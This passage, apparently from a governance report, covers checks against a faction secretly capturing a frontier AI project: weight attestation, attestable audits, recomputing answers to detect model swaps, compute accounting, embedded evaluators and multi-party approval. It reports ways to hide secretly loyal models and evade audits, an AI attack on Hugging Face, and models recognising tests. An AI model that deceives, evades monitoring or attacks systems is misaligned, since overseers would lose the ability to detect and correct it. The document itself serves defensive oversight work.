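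- Cohere, a smaller developer, includes itself among the parties that customers need not trust. Customers can inspect and rebuild its code, but Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some firmware from hardware and cloud companies is closed. Attestation proves only that this firmware is genuine and of a known version.

A customer of such a service may have excellent evidence that no employee can read a conversation, and still not know whether the model they are using is the one described in the company's safety report. To link the two, the company must also publish the hash of the weights and have the attested program report it to every customer. This seems a modest addition to a system that already attests its software, but it requires announcing every change to the weights, which companies that frequently update their models may dislike.

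Some smaller services already let customers check for themselves, with uneven results. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* tests several providers' attestations every day. In one snapshot, only one of the 22 models listed passed every automatic check, and half returned no usable attestation, in some cases because of timeouts or outdated model names. The registry also records that on 5 May 2026 a service silently supplied one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of DeepSeek-V3.1. Software detected the substitution by comparing the model it had requested with the one named in the attestation.

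Nothing suggests that this was malicious, but the customer would probably not have found out without the check. The check compared only names, and a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 that was loyal to insiders could carry the right name, which is why the hash of the weights matters.

### Tying an audit to the model that customers use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that connects an audit result to each answer a customer gets. The company and the auditor both check a sealed machine's attestation. The company then sends the machine the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. Neither sees what the other sent.

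The machine runs the tests and publishes the overall result in a public log, with a signed statement that includes the hashes of the model and the tests. To serve customers, another sealed machine fetches this statement and loads the company's model only if its hash matches the one in the statement. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the audit result. A customer who gets an alarming answer can take the statement that came with it to a regulator, and the company cannot plausibly say that some other model produced the answer.

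This deals with two weaknesses of ordinary audits. The company cannot train its model on tests it has never seen, and it cannot show the auditors one model and its customers another. Preventing that switch can matter more than the quality of the tests. In the earlier example, half of all captured projects would switch models, which left a 2.6% probability of capture after a clean result from a 99%-accurate audit. If attestation stopped nine in ten of those switches, the probability would be about 0.3%.

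The prototype is small and slow. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, sealed environments without GPUs, so they had to run the model on an ordinary processor. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers, and compared it with an uncompressed copy on a GPU.

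| | Sealed machine, compressed model | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The sealed machine was about 110 times slower and cost about 48 times as much per token, mostly because it didn't use a GPU. For the same work, each token cost only 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on an unsealed processor. Schnabl and colleagues think that running on GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

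Even a fivefold overhead may be acceptable for an audit, which happens once per model. It would be hard to accept for every customer's request, but a production service would avoid some of the prototype's overhead. Apple already runs a sealed service for a very large number of users.

If the full model does not fit in the sealed machine, the design allows the auditor to test a compressed version while the company serves the full one, with a signed record that the compressed version was made from the full model. The audit then covers a model that is closely related to the one customers use but not identical to it. That may be fine for a test of general knowledge, but people who fear a narrow loyalty should want the company to serve exactly the file that passed.

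The auditor must also be able to write the whole audit as a program in advance. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, a researcher had to read suspicious transcripts to catch saboteurs that the automated auditor had missed. Nobody can do that if the sealed machine releases only a score. The auditor could ask for the transcripts too, but the company would then have to consider what they reveal about its model.

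Everyone in this scheme has to trust the maker of the sealed hardware, here Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which signature to trust. Repeating it makes a forged result harder to pass off, but it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the systems would expose the weights and the tests.

### When the suspect owns the building

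People with physical access to a machine have defeated protections of this kind. This may not worry a hospital much if it rents computers from a large cloud company, because the company has little to gain from attacking its own machines. But in insider capture, the suspect may be the owner of the data centre, who has plenty of time, skilled engineers and unrestricted access to the hardware. Outsiders who rely on attestation therefore also have to control or monitor the premises.

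Outside inspectors could seal the servers, as Apple does, and inspect the seals without warning. They could keep their own cameras in the machine rooms, be present whenever anyone opens a server, and compare each chip with a list from its manufacturer. Apple's process includes an outside observer, which is important because a faction at the top of Apple could perhaps direct the company's own teams. An observer the company picks and pays is still less reassuring than one a regulator sends.

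Attestation is also more trustworthy if different companies own the model, the building and the chips. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company does not control the machine rooms, so its executives would need the cloud company's help to attack the hardware. Google, by contrast, trains Gemini, designs the chips that run it and owns the data centres, so outsiders who rely on an attestation from that hardware are mostly trusting Google itself.

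### Recomputing a sample of answers

Outsiders can check which model is running without relying on a special chip. They take some of the answers customers received and work out whether the committed weights would have produced them.

The company first publishes the hash of its weights. For every conversation, it records the question, the answer, any system prompt and the random seed, and it commits to those records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. The verifier then runs a random sample of them through the committed weights. This takes less computing time than generating the answers did, because a model generates tokens one at a time, while a verifier who already has the whole answer can process all its tokens at once.

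Because of rounding, even the same chip can give slightly different numbers under different loads, and this occasionally changes a word in the model's output. A verifier therefore needs to distinguish these harmless differences from those caused by another model.

*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) describes a method in which the service saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activity for every 32 tokens. The verifier repeats the calculation and accepts small differences. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of GPU.

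*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) showed that a verifier can often check which model is running from its output text alone. Language models choose each word partly at random, which normally makes it easier to pass off another model's output as the committed model's. If the service has to use an agreed random seed, the committed weights nearly determine every word. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a model from a copy compressed to four bits with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that, given one output from each, it would rank the compressed copy's as more suspicious more than 999 times in 1,000. A version that also uses fingerprints of the model's internal activity needed only two tokens.

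A related method guards against thieves who smuggle a model's weights out in its answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg and colleagues reported that the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the previous amount, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

These error rates are very good, but they were measured on changes that affect everything a model writes, such as compression. A faction's model might differ from the official one only slightly, so a check of the text alone could find nothing unusual in most answers. The switch does no harm, though, in conversations where both models would have written the same words. Fingerprints should be more sensitive, because different weights usually produce different internal activity even when the text is the same.

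Rare switches are harder to detect. Suppose that a faction diverts one conversation in 10,000 to its own model and that the test never misses a diverted one. The verifier has to recompute about 46,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 99% chance of including at least one that was diverted. If the test also wrongly flags one undiverted conversation in 10,000, the verifier can expect four or five false alarms, about as many as the real detections. Rerunning the flagged conversations under identical conditions would probably clear most of the false alarms. Someone who fears being singled out, such as a minister, would do better to have their own conversations checked than to rely on a random sample of everyone's.

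The records also have to be complete, since a verifier cannot sample a conversation that the company left out. Customers can help detect omissions if the service gives them a signed receipt with the hash of each conversation, which they can look for in the company's records.

To check from its answers which model is running, someone outside the company must have the weights and see customers' conversations. Anyone can do this for open-weight models. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared hosted versions of four Llama models with Meta's published weights, using only the text of the answers, and found that 11 of the 31 services did not match. For closed models, a trusted verifier would have to work in a secure room inside the company or on a sealed machine, and the sealed machine would again require a special chip.

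A zero-knowledge proof would avoid revealing the weights to anyone, but it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This rules it out for ordinary use, though perhaps not for a handful of very important answers.

### The machines that nobody attests

Even if all of this works and every customer gets the audited model, the use claim remains unproven. A faction could keep a stronger model on separate servers. Those servers would not send attestations, and no customer would ask for them.

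Confidential computing can make private use easier to hide. It is designed to stop administrators from seeing what happens inside a sealed machine, including colleagues who might otherwise notice something odd. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated monitoring that detects patterns of misuse without showing customers' conversations to staff. Similar monitoring would have to cover a company's own leaders and report to someone they do not control.

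Another approach is compute accounting, which tracks how many chips a project has and what each one was doing. Large models need specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few manufacturers. If outsiders can account for the use of every chip, little computing power is left over for a secret model.

Shavit (2023) proposed an early version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory that inspectors could later retrieve. Developers would keep enough training records to explain those snapshots, and inspectors could check the explanation by rerunning some of the training steps. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

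As with replayed training steps, a random sample may be enough. If a faction is using 1,000 of a project's 100,000 chips, inspectors who check about 460 have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the faction's. This works only if the faction's chips are on the inspectors' list, and if the inspectors check while the secret work is running or can find a reliable trace of it afterwards.

Later proposals rely on more kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, so that one can fail without undermining the others. The layers include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and arrangements that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Peigné and colleagues' devices for hashing the traffic between machines would fit into this scheme, as would the Machine Intelligence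 Research Institute's plan to rerun samples of recorded work on isolated computers.

An account of a project's computing could draw on four types of record:

- A chip inventory, which inspectors can compare with manufacturers' sales records and with the machines in the building, gives the total computing power available.
- Power records can show that supposedly idle chips are busy, but they cannot show which model a busy chip is running.
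- Network records can reveal a large training run, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. A model that is merely answering questions can run on a small group of chips with much less traffic to the outside.
- Declared workloads are the company's own list of jobs, with the chips and hours that each one used. Inspectors rerun samples to check that the jobs were real and took as long as the company claimed.

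The inventory can be nearly exact, since chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Accounting for their time is much harder. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, give an idea of the problem. A standard estimate puts the number of calculations in a training run at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained this model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes

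6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 calculations.

At 40% of an H100's top speed, about what Meta reported, this should take about 27 million GPU-hours. Meta reported about 31 million. Restarts, faults and other overheads could easily explain the difference, and there is no reason to suspect anything else. But an inspector with only the formula could not account for about 4 million hours, or 14% of the total. To get the error down to 1%, inspectors would need hourly records of what each chip was doing, and reruns that measure how fast the declared jobs run.

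Even 1% leaves a lot. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s running all year. For the last column of the table, assume that 16 chips can run one copy of a large model and that each copy can work on 50 tasks at once. (Both numbers are for illustration and vary a great deal with the model and the chip.)

| Error in the account | Chips it could hide | GPU-hours in a year | Compared with training Llama 3.1 405B | Tasks a hidden model could work on at once |
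|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.9 million | 3% | 300 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8.8 million | 28% | 3,100 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 44 million | 142% | 15,600 |

Compute accounting is strongest at ruling out the secret training of a new frontier model from scratch. An error of 1% would leave too little computing power unaccounted for, since frontier models now take far more to train than Llama 3.1 did. But that amount could still run a private workforce of 3,100 AI agents, which, working round the clock, would put in as many hours a week as 13,000 people with full-time jobs. The faction would not need to train anything, because it could run a copy of the company's best model with the restrictions removed.

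Small changes to a model are even easier to hide. By the same formula, fine-tuning a model of that size on 60 million tokens takes roughly 100 GPU-hours, which 1,000 hidden chips could finish in about six minutes. No realistic accounting of a company's computing would detect this, so proof of training and checks on the model in use have to catch such changes.

The same percentage error is more dangerous in a larger project. With a million chips, a 1% error would hide 10,000, enough to repeat Meta's training run in a little over four months. Inspectors should therefore set the error they will tolerate as a number of chips rather than a percentage.

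Attestation is more useful with a good inventory of chips. If every chip on the list has to report regularly which approved program it is running, a missed report is a reason to send an inspector. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in its system is a step in this direction, but it covers only the machines that serve Apple's users. A frontier project would have to list all its computers, including any it rents.

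Even a perfect account, with real chips, an approved program and correct hours, could contain an entry such as "internal research, 2,000 chips". Somebody would have to read the company's internal logs to find out who instructed the model and what they asked for.

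## Outside evaluators working inside the company

A company could let an outsider read those logs without publishing them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access like an employee's, and then tells the public what they found. Embedded evaluators can look for evidence on the use claim because they can question staff, follow a model through training and see how the company uses unreleased systems.

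In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators in.

### How an embedded evaluation runs

The evaluator and the company start by agreeing on a question. In the summer of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

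Anthropic then had the right to redact anything in the report that was not already public. It left METR's main conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about the redactions. A later table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR published the report on 5 November, a week after the work ended.

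The company has some influence over the evaluators' results, since it helps choose the question, controls their access and edits the evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating disagreements.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

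Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in the company's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

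On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the task of each:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their makers, will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
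- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It has also tentatively agreed to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

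| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six METR staff | Selected models, data and records, depending on the task |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |
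| Delay | METR published its November report a week after finishing work | OpenAI sees reports first and can ask for a delay |
| Payment | None to METR for the November report, apart from free use of models | None to Transluce, apart from computing, equipment and workspace |
| End | Anthropic promised ongoing access, but hosts METR by choice | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

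In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could see employees' conversations on Slack and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety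 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay is sensible when the problem is a security hole that thieves could use, but it gives an executive warning when the executive is the problem.

### The White House Accord

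On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

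By Anthropic's account, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that pledge while choosing the evaluator, the question and the terms itself. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that Altman had promised more.

### Rogue AI or rogue executives?

Nearly all of this work is about loss of control, in which an AI acts against the people who are supposed to direct it. Apollo asks what models do on their own initiative. GovAI's three priority areas are the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions, and model alignment. The Anthropic risk report that METR reviewed in 2025 covered nine routes to catastrophe, all of which began with a model acting autonomously.

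An evaluator's remit can even exclude capture by accident. OpenAI asks Apollo Research to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. If the chief executive has had a model made secretly loyal to them, that model is doing what the most senior developer intended. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work on whether models put a grader's preferences above the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. That is a reasonable way to measure misalignment, but it assumes the leaders are acting in good faith.

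Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a broader remit. He wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. METR could probably investigate a suspicious change to the training data under that description. But Amodei did not mention misconduct by executives, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic have dealt with sabotage by models and the automation of research.

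Evaluators looking for misaligned AI might still find a faction by accident, because they read some of the records that could reveal one. If such an evaluation would expose one captured project in twenty, a clean report would lower a 5% probability of capture only to about 4.8%. Readers would be wrong to take the report as general reassurance about the company, even if the evaluators did excellent work on the question they were asked.

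### What a capture audit would add

A capture audit would begin with the models whose safeguards the company has removed. Some employees have good reasons to use them, such as testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The evaluators would list every such model, who can use it, who approved their access and why. They would then check whether each person's use matches the stated reason, starting with the executives.

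To do this, evaluators need logs of internal use. A useful entry would record the person making the request, the hash of the weights, any system prompt, the safeguards in force, the full exchange and the computing it used. Much of the work inside a frontier company now passes between AI agents, so the log also has to trace each agent's task back to the human who started it. Otherwise an executive could set thousands of agents to work with one instruction, and the log would show only the agents' exchanges with each other.

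Evaluators can't read all of this, so they have to choose what to read. Suppose a company's staff have 10 million conversations with its models in three months, and 200 of them are part of a plot. An evaluator who reads 1,000 at random has about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 200. But if the plotters needed a model without safeguards, and only 20,000 conversations used one, reading 1,000 of those at random raises the chance to more than 99.9%, though the evaluator still has to recognise a suspicious conversation. The field that records which safeguards were off therefore helps the evaluator more than a great deal of extra reading time would.

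The log also has to be complete. Evaluators can compare it with the account of the company's computing, since a group of chips that ran for a month should have left a month of entries. They can also send test requests through every channel they know of and check whether the log records them. The log should be append-only, with copies kept outside the company.

Executives will object that their conversations include legal advice, personnel matters and merger plans. One compromise is to have another developer's AI model screen the conversations on a sealed machine, so that evaluators read only the ones it flags. But the evaluators, not the executives, should decide what the model looks for.

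Changes to training data need a similar record of who added what, when, and on whose authority. Evaluators would look most closely at additions that skipped the normal review or came from unusually senior people. They would then use the detection methods described earlier to check whether the added data could create a hidden loyalty.

Private channels to the most capable systems are the hardest to find, because the people who use them may have kept them out of every list. The evaluators could compare the models that the company has trained with the models that its staff know about, and ask the engineers who run the servers about any difference. The OpenAI agreements are poorly suited to this:

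- Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. If it learned that three executives had kept one for themselves, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives an unredacted report, but apparently not the public.
- An engineer who is not on Apollo's approved list could not discuss a suspicion with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI knowing.
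- Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal.

These restrictions are an inconvenience in a study of misaligned AI, but they would make a study of the company's own leaders almost worthless. Transluce's right to take disagreements directly to the board's committee helps if the committee is independent of the executives.

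### Is embedding worth having?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the worst risks appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. It adds that models can recognise when somebody is testing them.

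All of this applies to capture, perhaps with more force. A faction may never release the model it cares about, and no test of a public model would reveal who can log in to a private one. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, and its essay calls for employee-level access, which its agreement with OpenAI does not provide. Apollo therefore has an interest in this argument, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

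Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

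In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR will contradict its host, but weaker evidence that METR's staff, who have friends at the company, would accuse its chief executive of plotting to seize power.

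The complaint about size is harder to answer, because fifteen interviews are not many for a company with several thousand employees. AI can do some of the reading, and METR used its free allowance from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. Using Anthropic's models was fine for a study of research speed, but a capture audit would need another developer's models.

Anthropic could revoke METR's access. Doing so would embarrass the company publicly, but that would do little to deter a faction a few weeks from its goal.

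Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* raises another objection. Outsiders would see the same six evaluators with desks and badges in a captured company as in a clean one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Evaluators could address this by publishing what they found. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and judge difficult questions for themselves. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are good and make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones.

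### What METR has shown its readers

METR's reviews are the best guide to how much of this is possible in practice. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR listed the private material it had seen, including the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of facts on which the argument depended. It published the questions but could not publish the answers. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, and every capture audit should ask the same.

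METR then judged the redactions by four tests:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of information it was;
- whether the stated reasons were convincing;
- whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's;
- whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that the reasons for them were sound. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much computing had gone into Opus 4 and how the two models differed. Anthropic described this information in general terms at METR's suggestion.

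An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic fixed some of the problems before it came out. Those fixes presumably improved the risk report, but readers see only the remaining issues.

METR has continued these practices. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions.

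By contrast, readers of the November report on Anthropic know that it leaves out most of the best evidence. A British House of Commons committee asked for that evidence. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that these concerns justified withholding the material from the public but not from legislators. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

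For now, the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. That may be tolerable for an estimate of research speed, which outsiders can partly check against other evidence. But if evaluators reported that there was a satisfactory explanation for an unnamed executive's use of an unnamed model, and the company redacted the explanation, outsiders would have no way to check the evaluators' conclusion.

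### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside large banks. American bank examiners and the auditors of listed companies differ from METR in important ways.

| | Bank examiner | Auditor of a listed company | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to information | Federal law opens all the bank's affairs to examiners | A contract, plus laws against misleading auditors | An agreement with the company |
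| Who appoints them | A government agency | A committee of independent directors | The company |
| Who pays | The agency, often out of compulsory fees on banks | The company | METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies |
| If the company resists | The agency can impose fines and remove executives | The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts | The evaluator can complain or leave |
| If they do bad work | Courts rarely hold the agency liable | Investors can sue, and regulators can impose fines or bans | They mainly lose their reputation |
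| What the public sees | Very little, since examination reports are confidential | A short opinion | A report with redactions |

METR has the advantage in the last row because it has told the public more about Anthropic than a bank examiner could lawfully reveal about a bank. But the public can tolerate secrecy from bank examiners because their agency can act on what they find. An evaluator without that power depends on publication, so redactions do more damage here than in banking.

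Legal power doesn't guarantee success either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. They had noticed many of the problems but failed to make the bank fix them.

Financial auditors have a different kind of leverage. A listed company needs audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign can cause a crisis. No frontier company needs METR's signature to release a model or keep using one internally. If the law required one, METR's departure would do much more than embarrass the company.

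Even an auditor with that leverage can fail when the company's leaders are the problem. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts that trustees managed for it in Asia. Its auditor, EY, approved its financial statements for about a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, EY went three years without asking a bank in Singapore to confirm the large sums supposedly deposited there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard.

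After newspaper reports of fake sales, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second firm, KPMG, to investigate. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of Wirecard's past revenue because it had not received the necessary documents. The share price fell by about a quarter that day. In June two banks in the Philippines told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that Wirecard's deposit documents were false. EY refused to approve the latest accounts, and a week later Wirecard filed for insolvency. EY blamed an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients of public importance.

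EY had far more staff, money and legal standing than METR has, but it failed because it accepted evidence about the suspects that the suspects themselves had handled. Evaluators who ask an AI company for its logs of internal use and read whatever file it sends are in the same position. They should collect the logs from the servers themselves and compare them with records that the company's leaders do not control, such as a cloud provider's bills. KPMG did not prove fraud, but it helped investors reach their own conclusions by saying publicly which documents it had failed to get.

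### How the public could trust evaluators less

Several evaluators, like repeated audits, help only if they do not all miss the same things. The field is currently small, its members know one another, and METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An accounting firm or a team from another country might know less about AI but would have different personal ties and blind spots. Each additional evaluator also increases the risk of leaks.

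Rotating evaluators limits how close they get to the people they examine. American law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step down after five years. AI evaluators currently have the opposite problem, because a team that stays for six weeks barely has time to learn where the records are. A term of two or three years, with staggered replacements, would give them time to learn how the company works without growing too close to its staff.

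An outside body could choose the evaluators, with the companies paying into a common fund, much as national banks pay fees to their regulator. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment, but it depends on Anthropic for access and can't do this kind of work without an invitation. If a regulator issued the invitation, METR could criticise its host more freely. For a government project, the regulator might answer to the people under suspicion, so a legislature or a court would be a better choice.

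The easiest improvement is for evaluators to publish a statement whenever a company refuses one of their requests. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Such statements become much more informative if every evaluator asks every company for the same things. Suppose captured companies would refuse to hand over executives' logs 80% of the time and clean companies 70% of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of capture only from 5% to 5.7%. If a common standard brought the refusal rate among clean companies down to 20%, a refusal would raise the probability from 5% to about 17%. Clean companies that hand over their logs make it harder for a captured one to pass off its refusal as normal practice.

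## Requiring several parties to approve training and release

Evaluators can usually report a secret change to a model only after someone has made it. Multi-party approval is meant to keep such a change from taking effect by having the project's software accept only changes that several people have authorised.

Frontier projects already have a weak, informal version of this check, because an executive cannot train a large model alone and the engineers who do the work can refuse. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, and that replacing human workers with AI could end this reliance. A formal approval rule would keep some people's consent necessary even after the project no longer needs their labour.

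### Which changes need approval

If the rule covered only the release of new models, a faction could still alter the data beforehand or the system prompt afterwards. A fuller rule would cover at least these changes:

| Change | What the approvers sign | What has to refuse an unapproved version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The hash of the dataset and a description of what is new | The program that feeds data to the run |
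| Training code and settings | The hash of the code and the permitted settings | The training cluster |
| Data filters | The hash of the filter and its test results | The program that prepares the data |
| Access to weights | The person's name, purpose and time limit | The storage system |
| System prompt | The exact text | The program that serves the model |
| Deployment | The hash of the weights and the test results | The program that serves the model |
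| The approval rule itself | The new list of approvers or the new threshold | All of these systems |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party approval for changes to datasets, updates to filters and the deployment of new models. Before deployment, they also want an independent check that the model matches an approved checkpoint, and a log of who approved it, what testing took place and how the model should behave. To find out whether someone has weakened a filter, they suggest planting malicious samples that it should catch.

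System prompts belong on the list because of cases like the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025. The last row matters most, because anyone who can edit the list of approvers can add enough allies to approve everything else.

### How "k of n" works

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n approvers can authorise a change, but fewer than k cannot. In the simplest version, each approver has a separate signing key and the software counts the valid signatures. A threshold signature instead uses a single key divided into n shares.

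The division relies on school algebra. Three points determine a parabola, but two do not. Suppose the key is the number 7 and the rule is three of five. A computer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

It gives the five approvers the values of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three approvers can work out the curve and its value at zero, which is the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two approvers cannot do this, because a parabola through their two points could have any value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that gives two approvers no information about the key.

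If the approvers reassembled the key on one computer to sign, whoever controlled that computer could copy the key. In a threshold signature, each approver instead uses their share to produce a partial signature on their own device, and software combines any three of these into one ordinary signature. If the approvers also generate the shares jointly, the complete key never exists anywhere. But the combined signature usually doesn't reveal who signed, so the project should also keep the individual approvals for investigators.

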